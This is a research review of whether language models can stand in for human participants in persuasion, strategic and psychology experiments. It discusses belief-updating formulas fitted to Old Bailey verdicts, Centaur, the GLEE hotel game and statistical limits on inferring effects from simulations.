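The researchers tested the prompts on transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. The model plays the court and reads the evidence in three batches, then estimates the likelihood of guilt and gives an answer on whether it would convict.

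Large models usually shifted in the direction the formula suggests. When the strongest evidence against the defendant came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 55.5 percent of cases after the first batch under Bayes' rule and in 88.0 percent when told to over-react. GPT-5's conviction rate fell from 87.0 to 26.1 percent when the model was told to stay halfway toward its starting belief.

It's less clear that the models followed the formulas exactly. The starting belief appears to have been 50 percent. If so, neither formula can move a belief across 50 percent, and a court that convicts whenever guilt is more likely than not would give the same verdicts under all three rules. The large changes make sense if the models required more certainty before convicting, but they would also occur if the models treated the formula as a general hint to be bold or cautious.

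To compare the model's verdicts with real ones, the researchers went through these steps:

1. A language model rated the strength of the evidence in 56,623 cases from 446 court sessions.
2. For each session, a statistical program found the α, the β and the threshold for conviction that best explained the actual verdicts.
3. In ten randomly chosen sessions, language models judged the cases with a prompt containing the formula and the fitted parameters.
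4. The same models judged the cases again with a persona prompt that described the same tendencies in words. There were four personas, depending on whether α and β were above or below 1.

| Model | Formula | Persona | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.2% | 71.1% | +9.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.6% | 64.2% | +6.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72.3% | 67.0% | +5.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 66.9% | 62.1% | +4.8 |
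| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 73.6% | +4.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.8% | 79.6% | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 57.0% | −2.1 |

The formula helped the five stronger models by 4.7 to 9.1 points. But the parameters came from the verdicts of the same sessions, and the paper doesn't describe setting any cases aside for the test. The formula prompt therefore contained more precise information about the answers than the persona prompt did. It would be fairer to fit the parameters on half of a session's cases and predict the other half. Llama-3.3-70B with a persona also did better than every model with a formula except Claude Sonnet 4.

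The fitted parameters also summarize how a whole court behaved rather than describing one person's mind. The paper treats them as the judge's, but juries helped decide these trials too, and a session averaged 127 cases.

#### Training models with the formulas

Small models followed the formulas poorly, so the researchers trained three of them with a reward for stating beliefs close to the formula's answer. This reduced the average error, measured against the formula rather than people's answers, by 26.5 percent for parameter values outside the training range. The improvement carried over less well to different formulas. Models trained only on Grether's formula followed Bayes' rule, a special case of it, more closely, but all three followed the formula for motivated reasoning less closely.

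The researchers also trained the three small models as prosecutors, with a reward for raising the court's belief in guilt. GPT-5-mini played the court, following either Bayes' rule every time or a mixture of formulas. The table gives the average rise in belief. The court starts at 50 percent, so the largest possible rise is 0.5. In the last two columns, the court's parameters come from the Old Bailey sessions.

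| Sender | Mixed test: trained on Bayes only | Mixed test: trained on mixture | Old Bailey test: trained on Bayes only | Old Bailey test: trained on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.406 | 0.455 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.397 | 0.443 | 0.204 | 0.344 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.445 | 0.456 | 0.419 | 0.390 |

Varied training helped Llama and Qwen in both tests, especially with the Old Bailey parameters. Mistral gained little in the mixed test and did worse in the other. The gains show that these senders can handle a wider range of formulas, but not that they would persuade more people.

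### Centaur and the psychology experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build a single model that could predict human behavior in almost any psychology experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset that describes experiments and people's choices in ordinary language. It covers more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

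The resulting model, Centaur, predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. That figure comes from *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a comment that praises the dataset but disputes the theoretical claims. One of Centaur's tests used economic games in which participants guessed the choices of either a person or an artificial player with similar statistics. Centaur guessed 64 percent of the human choices correctly and 35 percent of the artificial ones. The people in the original study had also found humans easier to predict.

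Some critics suspect that Centaur takes shortcuts. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, researchers removed the instructions for a task or replaced them with misleading ones, and Centaur still generally predicted people's choices better than the specialized models did. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raises a similar concern.

For example, suppose people in an experiment repeat their previous choice 80 percent of the time. A model that copies each person's last choice will be right 80 percent of the time, using no other information about the experiment. But if the model plays by itself, it will repeat its first choice in every round, while people switch about once every five rounds.

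So it matters whether Centaur can also generate realistic behavior. Musslick (2025) accepts that it predicts well but argues that the behavior it generates differs systematically from people's, so it isn't yet a reliable simulated participant. Binz and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion from their own tests, in which Centaur played without seeing a real person's choices. A researcher who wants to use Centaur to simulate a hotel customer should therefore have it play whole games and compare them with games played by people.

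Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching people's behavior is evidence of sharing their mental processes. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads toward a unified model of behavior without cognition. The paper also notes that the 2024 version presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the *Nature* version toned down that claim. This objection matters much more to a researcher who wants to know why customers stop trusting an agent than to a company that only wants to forecast bookings.

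### How much human data each method needs

| Method | Human data | Evidence with a new sender | Evidence with a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B | 110 people in the hotel game | none; the same six experts in training and test | none; the GLEE test used unmodified models |
| Rule-based receiver | 210 people in the hotel game | one point more accurate with six unfamiliar experts | none |
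| Formula in the prompt | about 127 verdicts per court session | none with human receivers | none with human choices outside the trials |
| Centaur | about 60,000 people in 160 experiments | none in a persuasion game | strong predictions across many tasks, but disputed simulations |

Fine-tuning can work well with little data. Shapira and colleagues used at most two ten-round games per person against each of six experts, so 110 people supplied no more than 13,200 choices. Centaur's training data contain over 750 times as many. But the choices Shapira and colleagues used all come from the game they wanted to predict, so someone studying a new game would have to collect new data.

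The formulas need the least data if a researcher takes the parameters from earlier experiments on how people update their beliefs. They're also the easiest to move to another game, since they apply wherever someone weighs evidence. But they don't cover everything a hotel customer does. A customer also has to work out what kind of agent they are dealing with, and the formulas need a value for the strength of each review, which depends on the agent's honesty.

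Only the rule-based receiver has improved predictions of how people respond to unfamiliar senders. Shapira and colleagues chose a second group of senders to differ greatly in strategy from the first, but both groups followed simple decision trees and picked their messages from reviews of the same hotels. A language model that writes its own messages would be a much harder test.

The existing data would allow a test that combines fine-tuning with the broader range of experts. A researcher could fine-tune Llama on data from people who met the first six experts, have it play against experts drawn from all 1,179 rules, and train a choice predictor on those games. Testing the predictor on the 35 people who met the other six experts could then show whether the fine-tuned model learned how people respond to persuasion in general or only how they respond to the first six experts.

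## Where do simulated participants behave differently from people?

In GLEE's persuasion game, people playing the buyer earned far more than any of the thirteen language models. Researchers have studied other differences, such as variety, depth of reasoning and generosity, mostly in games about dividing money, sharing costs or guessing numbers. Most of those experiments haven't been repeated with a sender and a receiver, so it's uncertain how far the findings apply to persuasion.

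### Buyers in GLEE

The table uses the same adjusted scale on which Shapira and colleagues compared sellers, with Gemini 1.5 Flash at zero:

| Buyer | Earnings | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| People | +54.8 | 8.9 |
| Mistral Large (the best model) | +28.3 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +25.3 | 4.2 |
| o3-mini | +24.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | +15.1 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | – |

Shapira and colleagues compared average earnings in each role and called human behavior "markedly more extreme" than the models'. These averages don't show that individual people differ more from one another than models do.

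People's lead over Gemini 1.5 Flash also doesn't show that they are better at spotting lies. Averaged over GLEE's 15 combinations of prior and value, a buyer who bought every product would earn 25 percent of the price per round, and one who bought only the good products would earn 70 percent. That 46-point gap is smaller than people's lead. If the lead is also measured as a percentage of the price, then either Flash earned less than it would have by buying everything, or the statistical adjustment overstates the lead. The adjustment could be wrong because people played only some versions of the game. But if Flash did earn less than it would have by buying everything, the products it turned down were on average worth more than they cost.

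People may therefore have earned more just by buying readily when a good product was worth several times the price. In the free-text games that Shapira and colleagues later used for forecasting, buyers accepted almost twelve times as often as they refused. A researcher could settle this by using GLEE's public data to count how many good and bad products people and models turned down in the same versions of the game. The count should include only games in which Gemini 1.5 Flash was the seller, because people faced no other seller.

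### People vary more than copies of one model

A thousand simulated participants are usually one model run a thousand times with the same prompt. Their choices differ only because the model picks each word partly at random.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, measured how much variety this produces in a game about rival AI companies. In each round, two players each choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development pays more and moves the company further ahead. The company leading at the end wins a large prize but may lose everything, and this risk increases with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development.

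Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to group similar records of the first five rounds played by 340 people and seven models, with 60 records per model. The program found eleven common patterns.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | all eleven patterns |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% of records fit no pattern |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | all records in two patterns |
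| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 93% in the same two patterns |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 95% in three patterns |

GPT-5.4-nano almost matched people's average, yet most of its games didn't resemble any common way of playing.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. A sample of 340 people is more likely to include a rare pattern than a sample of 60 games. Each model also played against a copy of itself, so a cautious model never had to react to a reckless rival, as cautious people sometimes did. But sample size can't explain all of the difference. When Pham and colleagues sorted people into four broad types, 39 percent were cautious starters and 50 percent were aggressive starters who tended to copy their opponent. GPT-5-nano was a cautious starter 99 percent of the time, and the three Gemini models almost never were.

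In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, in the 2024 Qwen 2.5 models. A higher temperature spread the answers more widely around one typical answer but didn't create several types of player. Pooling models with different sizes and settings did more to match the variation among people, raising Teo's measure of spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people.

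An invented example shows why this would matter in the hotel game. Suppose 100 people have just caught an agent lying. Fifty never book with that agent again, and the other fifty book every time. Suppose also that 100 simulated customers each have a 50 percent chance of booking in any round. Both groups would average 50 bookings per round, but over the next five rounds, only about three simulated customers would refuse every time, compared with fifty of the people. A researcher would have to follow each participant through the game to detect this difference.

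Simulated participants may also use less varied wording when they write. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared 30 people with GPT-4o at editing article summaries. For summaries aimed at children, GPT-4o's versions were nearly twice as long as people's and used a smaller share of distinct words. The extra length explains some of the lower share, since longer texts repeat more words.

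### How many steps ahead?

Economists often describe strategic thinking in levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A level-1 player gives the best reply to a level-0 player, a level-2 player to a level-1 player, and so on. The types of sender and receiver that Cai and Wang found in their cheap-talk experiment fit this scheme.

Two games are useful for measuring levels of strategic reasoning. In the beauty contest, everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more.

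| Level | Beauty contest | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 18 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 17 |

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Gao, Burtch and colleagues ran the 11–20 game 1,000 times with each of eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and compared the answers with those of 108 people from an earlier experiment. Every model's distribution of answers differed significantly from people's. People typically asked for 17, which corresponds to level-3 reasoning, while the more advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's answers were more spread out than people's.

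It's less clear that the models reasoned less deeply. When Gao and colleagues asked for explanations, the two Claude 3 models sometimes claimed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one *more* than the other. A player who misread the rule that way would also choose high numbers. Claude 3 Opus also justified high requests as fairer, because they give the other player a better chance of the bonus. A high request can come from shallow reasoning, a misunderstanding or generosity, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

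The level assigned to a guess also depends on where the reasoning is assumed to start. In Teo's beauty contest, the largest Qwen model guessed 44.44 almost every time. That doesn't match any level in the table, which starts from 50, but it is two steps down from 100 (100 × 2/3 × 2/3). People's guesses in the original experiment averaged 36.7 and were spread over several levels.

### Learning during a game

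People change their behavior as they learn about the other players. Teo tested whether models do the same in a public goods game, which works like the token game that Shi and colleagues used but lasts ten rounds. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round, and each token in the shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. People typically contribute about half their tokens at first and fewer later. In the human data Teo used, contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens per round, but the Qwen models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

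Teo concludes that these models are static players, meaning that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training associates with that kind of game and stays there. The largest model did contribute more when the game had no fixed end, but it didn't cut its contribution in an announced final round.

Another explanation is that the simulated groups had no variety. In human groups, willing contributors become less generous when they meet people who are unwilling to contribute. Four copies of one model have no free-rider to react to. The largest model did react when told what the others contributed on average, about as strongly as many people do. Grouping it with three scripted players who contribute less each round would test whether it learns from experience. The finding may also be specific to smaller models. Teo notes that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality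 but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which covers 25 models, reports that cooperation did collapse in the last round.

Some newer models learn an opponent's patterns faster than people do. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people from an earlier experiment in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs. Many of the programs followed a fixed pattern 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's last move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 found the patterns sooner than people and won more often, though people eventually reached a similar win rate against these programs. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, possibly because it couldn't make sense of a long history.

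To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's moves. The program for human players counts how often the opponent plays each move. The programs for Gemini also count which of the opponent's moves tend to follow which. Against an opponent who repeats rock, paper, scissors, counting single moves shows only that all three are equally common, but counting sequences predicts every move. The program for human players can still learn the pattern by tracking which of its own moves worked in each situation, but only after trying them. These programs describe average players, and predicting a person's moves well doesn't prove that the person thinks the way the program works.

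A hotel customer would need the same ability to work out an agent's habits from a few rounds. If it carries over, a recent model would catch an exaggerating agent too early to stand in for a typical person. Older models had the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with a similar ten-round game in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. A correction that works for one generation of models could therefore make simulated customers less realistic when applied to the next.

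### Too generous or too calculating?

Many studies find models fairer and more cooperative than people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of such studies, cites one in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time in a single round, compared with 37 percent for people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) reports a larger gap over 100 rounds. When partners kept changing, people cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several open models cooperated more than 80 percent.

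In other games, models are closer to equilibrium than people are. The equilibrium guess in a beauty-contest game is zero, because any positive average gives someone a reason to guess lower. One study that Teo cites found that recent models guessed around 18 on average, compared with 37 for people.

The direction of the difference also depends on the model. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models divide money with another player. In the dictator game, the other player has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything, so a strategic player should offer more. Only five models offered more in the ultimatum game. Four models were consistently more generous than people.

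In persuasion games, a cooperative receiver would trust the sender too much, while one that followed the theory of one-shot cheap talk would ignore the sender. Results for receivers are also mixed. Chat-Bison booked more hotels than people did, while Gemini 1.5 Flash may have refused too many products in GLEE.

#### Retrieval as an explanation

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo proposes a single explanation for these differences:

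human choice = classical prediction + δ

model choice = classical prediction

The classical prediction is what a fully calculating player would do. The term δ stands for what limited attention, memory and calculation add to human choices, including habits such as imitation and concern for fairness. Teo argues that these limits don't affect models in well-known games, because textbooks in their training data already contain the solutions. In unfamiliar games, models should also deviate from the classical prediction, but with a different structure from people's deviations.

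Teo proposes four tests of whether a player's deviations have a human structure:

- They should depend on features of the game, such as the stakes.
- They should lean in the direction that a known human bias predicts.
- In repeated games, earlier choices should influence later ones.
- They should stay about the same when the instructions are reworded.

Teo also predicts that people deviate more when they face an identifiable opponent than when they face an anonymous group. If so, the hotel game should be hard for a model to simulate, because it has a single named agent.

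These tests have not yet been run. Teo wrote the paper before collecting any evidence for the theory, and the level-k study doesn't include them, although it examines the related idea that models retrieve a fixed level.

GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. This is hard to explain with the simple version of the theory, in which models retrieve textbook answers. The classical prediction, explained in game theory textbooks, is that nobody cooperates, so a model that retrieved it would have cooperated less than people. The theory fits the beauty contest much better than it fits games about cooperation.

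Training for helpfulness may explain why simulated participants cooperate more than people. In Teo's public goods game, Qwen models trained to follow instructions made larger opening contributions than versions without that training, and the training affected those contributions more than any other setting did. Gao and colleagues likewise suggest that training models to be harmless inclines them more toward fairness.

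### Sensitivity to wording

A simulated participant can change its behavior when the experimenter changes only the wording. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in the 11–20 game when Gao and colleagues gave the instructions in Chinese instead of English. Assigning GPT-3.5 a role, such as a human or a rational player, narrowed its answers to a depth of reasoning that is rare in people. Giving the models the demographic details of 143 real participants did not make their answers more varied or more humanlike.

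Players' names can also affect how simulated participants behave. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), the larger model's acceptance of offers in the ultimatum game changed with the players' titles and genders. The smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at about the same rate.

Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on a game told through several cover stories, with the words "safe" and "unsafe" replaced by the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed how the model played when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe. Pham and colleagues treat this as a warning sign rather than a firm result, because the model also failed a test of whether it understood this version. In their main test, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22 percent of the time.

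People also respond to wording, so a realistic simulated participant should change its answers when people do, and only then. Gao and colleagues tested this with two variants of the 11–20 game. One variant also pays the bonus to a player who asks for 20 when the other player asks for 11. This led more people to choose 19, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus didn't respond to the change. In the other variant, every request from 11 to 19 costs the player the same amount. This had little effect on people but shifted the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

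A similar check for the hotel game would involve rewording the instructions, reversing the order of "Go" and "Don't Go", and giving the same versions to people. GLEE can't provide this evidence because its prompts all follow one style.

### Remembering famous experiments

A model may reproduce a human result because it has read about the experiment. Gao and colleagues tested for this by asking each model 100 times to write out the instructions for the beauty contest and the 11–20 game. The models wrote the beauty contest instructions correctly 75 to 100 percent of the time, but almost never did so for the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, while most of the models Gao and colleagues tested reasoned less deeply than people in the 11–20 game. Memorization would produce this pattern, but the two games also differ in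 other ways.

A model may have seen a game's instructions in training even if it can't recite them. Changing a famous game so that the remembered answer is wrong would be a stronger test. Suppose the winner of the beauty contest is whoever guesses closest to two thirds of the average, plus 10. Starting from 50, one and two steps of reasoning now give 43.3 and 38.9, and the equilibrium is 30. A model that still guesses 22 is probably recalling the original game.

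This problem could affect persuasion games too. Shapira and colleagues have published GLEE's code and data on GitHub, where the hotel game's human data have also been public. A newer model could have been trained on the choices a researcher wants it to simulate. To check, the researcher could have the model continue both published games and new ones with new hotels and players, then compare its accuracy on the two sets. Much lower accuracy on the new games would suggest memorization.

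### Where simulations match people

Simulations have also reproduced many human results. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites successful replications of about 75 percent of 156 experiments in psychology and management, and of eight of nine classic experiments on business operations.

In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.94 between the predicted and actual effects. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the method on unpublished studies, so GPT-4's memory of published results is unlikely to explain the whole result.

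These successes are compatible with the failures because they mostly concern the average effect of changing something. Suppose a friendlier message raises the share of people who agree from 40 to 50 percent, and the share of simulated participants from 70 to 80. The simulation matches the 10-point effect exactly, even though it overstates agreement by 30 points both before and after the change. It could also match the effect if its participants varied far less than people do, since an average doesn't depend on how individuals differ. Survey experiments also usually ask for a single response, so early mistakes can't build up over many rounds.

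Some successes involve strategic games. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) describes a "digital twin" of earlier game experiments, with language models in place of the human players. Llama closely reproduced how often people cooperated across the games, including where they departed from the rational choice, while Qwen stayed closer to equilibrium. This is good evidence that a model can match people's average choices across a family of games, but as in the hotel study, the result depends on the choice of model.

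*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulated players with people in a repeated cooperation game played between neighbors in a network. The simulated groups reproduced how overall cooperation changed over time, but individual simulated players differed from one another less than people did and followed different rules in responding to what others had done. Similarly, Llama-3-8B had a realistic booking rate in the hotel game but produced the least useful data for forecasting.

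## What conclusions about people can a simulation support?

The conclusions about people that a simulation can support depend on which human data the researcher has checked it against. The hotel game allows at least four kinds of claim, and each requires its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This design works as a pilot | a check of the design itself, followed by a human study |
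| People will choose to go in this round | accurate forecasts for people whose data the predictor has not seen |
| Changing the sender's strategy will change bookings by 10 points | people randomly assigned to each strategy |
| People refuse because they distrust the agent | an experiment in which distrust and its rivals predict different choices |

### Trying out a design

Piloting a study is the easiest use of simulation to defend, because people still take part in the real study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes running an early draft of a study on simulated participants and reading their reasoning to see whether different demographic groups interpret a question the same way. This can work even if the simulated participants don't closely resemble people, because the researcher can reread any sentence a model misreads and judge whether a person might misread it too.

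Using a simulated pilot to decide what to leave out of a human study is riskier. Gröner and Chiou simulated their editing task before giving it to people. In the simulation, two methods for learning a user's writing style helped after a single edited summary and then stopped improving, so the researchers gave people 10 summaries instead of 20. With people, only one method showed improvement between the first summary and the last, and the participants in that group seemed tired and mostly deleted sentences. The groups had only 8 to 13 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But people may also learn more slowly than GPT-4o did, and the shortened study was less likely to detect that.

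Simulations may be even less useful for choosing which ideas to test. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman and colleagues discuss an attempt to replicate 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of cases where the human studies had found none. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 20 would work with people. At those rates, about 16 of the 20 good ideas and 66 of the 80 bad ones would pass the simulation. About a fifth of the ideas that passed would work, the same share as before the screening. Some of the human studies may have missed real effects, so the actual false-alarm rate could be lower.

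### An accurate predictor can get an effect backwards

In this invented example, 200 people reach the last round of a hotel game. Half play with Greedy, which always sends the best review, and half with Honest, which sends the worst review if the hotel is bad. A predictor forecasts each person's choice.

| | Greedy | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to go, and went | 45 | 45 |
| Predicted to go, but stayed home | 5 | 15 |
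| Predicted to stay home, but went | 15 | 5 |
| Predicted to stay home, and did | 35 | 35 |
| Total predicted to go | 50 | 60 |
| Total who went | 60 | 50 |

The predictor is correct for 80 out of 100 people with each expert, and it gets the total number of bookings right, at 110. But it forecasts that switching from Greedy to Honest will raise bookings by 10 points, when the switch lowers them by 10. This could happen if the predictor underestimates how much people trust Greedy and overestimates how much they trust Honest.

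At 80 percent accuracy, the predicted booking rate can be off by as much as 20 points for each expert, and the difference between the experts by as much as 40. Even at 95 percent accuracy, the difference can be off by up to 10 points. The error in the difference depends on whether the mistakes push the two experts' predicted rates in different directions, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. Hullman and colleagues cite a similar demonstration by Egami and colleagues, in which labels with 90 percent accuracy biased a regression estimate by roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

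The hotel studies haven't tested this kind of claim directly. Even when the experts were unfamiliar, Shapira and colleagues scored predictions of individual choices, not of the difference in bookings between one expert and another. Their predictors also relied on each person's real choices from earlier rounds. For a sender that doesn't exist yet, a researcher would have to simulate those choices.

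Simulating more customers doesn't correct a difference between simulated customers and real ones. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) presents cheap, large samples as a key advantage of language models. In its example, 1,000 simulated responses give a better than 99.9 percent chance of detecting a small effect, compared with about 52 percent for 100. Those probabilities are correct for an effect among simulated participants. In the hotel example, a million simulated customers would make the researcher almost certain of a 10-point rise that doesn't happen with people.

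#### Evidence from a large experiment

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested the difference between predicting answers and predicting effects. They used an experiment on 11 ways of trying to change climate beliefs and behavior, with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predicted each person's answers from a profile, and Li and Ji compared these predictions with those from two standard regression methods.

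| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer, in points out of 100 | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average error in the effect of an intervention | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models predicted answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors on effects were about twice as large. The regressions had the advantage of training on human answers, and larger language models might do better than these three. A researcher who checked only the predictions of answers would not have known about the larger errors on effects.

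Choosing a prompt by the same standard, fit to individual answers, made the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using only people who had received no intervention, since a researcher planning a new experiment would have no others. The prompt that included answers from similar respondents fitted best, but it increased the error in the estimated effect in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of environmental action, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt based on a psychological theory reduced the error in 8 of 9 combinations, but a researcher choosing by fit would not have consistently picked it.

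The models also linked beliefs to actions too closely. Among people, the correlation between climate belief and action was 0.11, while in the simulations it ranged from 0.39 to 0.75 depending on the prompt. If simulated hotel customers have the same tendency, a review that convinces them would lead to a booking more often than a review that convinces real people.

### Why people choose as they do

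Suppose a simulation correctly predicts that customers book less after an agent misleads them. They might distrust the agent, or the bad stay might have put them off hotels in general. Either could make them refuse in the next round, so the correct prediction doesn't show which explanation is right. An experimenter could test this by giving a random half of the customers a new agent right after the bad stay. Bookings should recover with the new agent if the customers distrusted the old one, but not if they were put off hotels in general.

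Asking the simulated customer to explain its answers is a poor substitute. Hullman and colleagues review evidence that a model's explanation can leave out parts of the prompt that changed the answer. People's explanations are also unreliable, but researchers have had much longer to learn how they go wrong.

A prompt that improves predictions doesn't reveal people's reasons. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, revised 2026), Horton, Filippas and Manning had models choose between ways of dividing money. They told some simulated players to care only about fairness, others only about the total payoff, and others only about their own payoff, then found the mixture of the three that best matched human choices in six simple games. In new two-stage games, this approach had a mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without such instructions.

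Horton and colleagues call the inference that people are a mixture of these three types "too strong" for now. When they fitted all four models to the same human choices, the best mixture for GPT-4o included 10 percent fair players, while the best mixtures for the other three included none. The share of people who care about fairness can't depend on which language model the researcher used, so these mixtures can't all describe people accurately.

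### The debate over replacing human subjects

Horton and colleagues compare simulated participants to *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. Economists give this imaginary person a budget and preferences and work out what he would do, knowing that real people behave differently. A language model can play a similar role in any situation a researcher can describe in words.

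In a 1986 survey, about 82 percent of people said a store acts unfairly if it raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues gave the question to GPT-4, varying the new price up to $100 and assigning political views from socialist to libertarian. The simulated participants generally judged larger increases less fair, and those on the right objected less. Variations like these cost very little to run, and the interesting ones can become hypotheses for a human study. Horton and colleagues say that results about people still need to be confirmed with human participants. They also argue that a simulation doesn't need to be perfect to help choose experiments, since trained social scientists are surprisingly bad at forecasting results. All three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulations, and Horton advises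 Anthropic.

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) have the more ambitious goal of simulating data that researchers can use as if it came from people. They consider current models ready for pilots and exploratory studies, and hope that simulations will eventually allow complete studies without human subjects, including tests of policies too large to try out. They identify five obstacles: too little variety, inaccurate portrayals of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, humanlike answers produced by nonhuman processes, and failure in new situations. They argue that all five can be addressed, partly because most studies have used only a few of the available techniques and partly because models keep improving.

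Only three of the studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed tested simulations on data that the model could not have seen. One was the study in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. On a measure adjusted for sampling error, GPT-4 scored 91 percent and ordinary people who guessed the results scored 84 percent. Much of GPT-4's success may therefore have come from results that were easy to guess, and the researchers didn't report how it did on the hard ones. Anthis and colleagues want researchers to register simulated predictions in advance, along with forecasts by human experts.

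Critics object that success on known results doesn't justify trusting new ones. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, treat simulated answers as measurements of human answers, so the simulated answers can replace the human ones only if they are free of error. Hullman and colleagues draw two requirements from this work. The model must not have trained on the situations in question, or its test results will look too good. Its errors must also not distort the quantity being estimated, as happened when they leaned in opposite directions for Greedy and Honest. A researcher can't confirm that a new experiment meets the second requirement without human data from that experiment. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that simulated subjects should "amplify, rather than fully replace" human ones.

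Teo instead proposes relying on simulated players only in games where people behave much as classical theory predicts. That seems safe but not very useful, because in those games a researcher could just use the theory.

All these researchers accept that confirming a result about people requires human data, but they disagree about how much a simulation's success in one setting should raise confidence in another. Horton and colleagues expect simulations to transfer to nearby settings governed by the same theory, as theirs did between the two kinds of money game. Hullman and colleagues reply that such successes provide no statistical guarantee.

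A researcher can get a limited guarantee of a simulation's accuracy by defining the full set of situations in advance and testing a random sample of them. The hotel game is well suited to this because it has exactly 1,179 possible scripted experts. If people played against 30 chosen at random, the simulation's average error on those 30 would be an unbiased estimate of its average error on all 1,179. Shapira and colleagues picked their twelve experts deliberately, so their results can't be extended to all 1,179 in this way. Even with a random sample, the estimate wouldn't apply to a language model that writes its own messages.

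### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that uses human data to remove a simulation's average error. It needs matched cases, in which the researcher has both a person's choice and the simulated choice for the same situation. In its simplest form:

corrected average = simulated average + average of (human − simulated) on the matched cases

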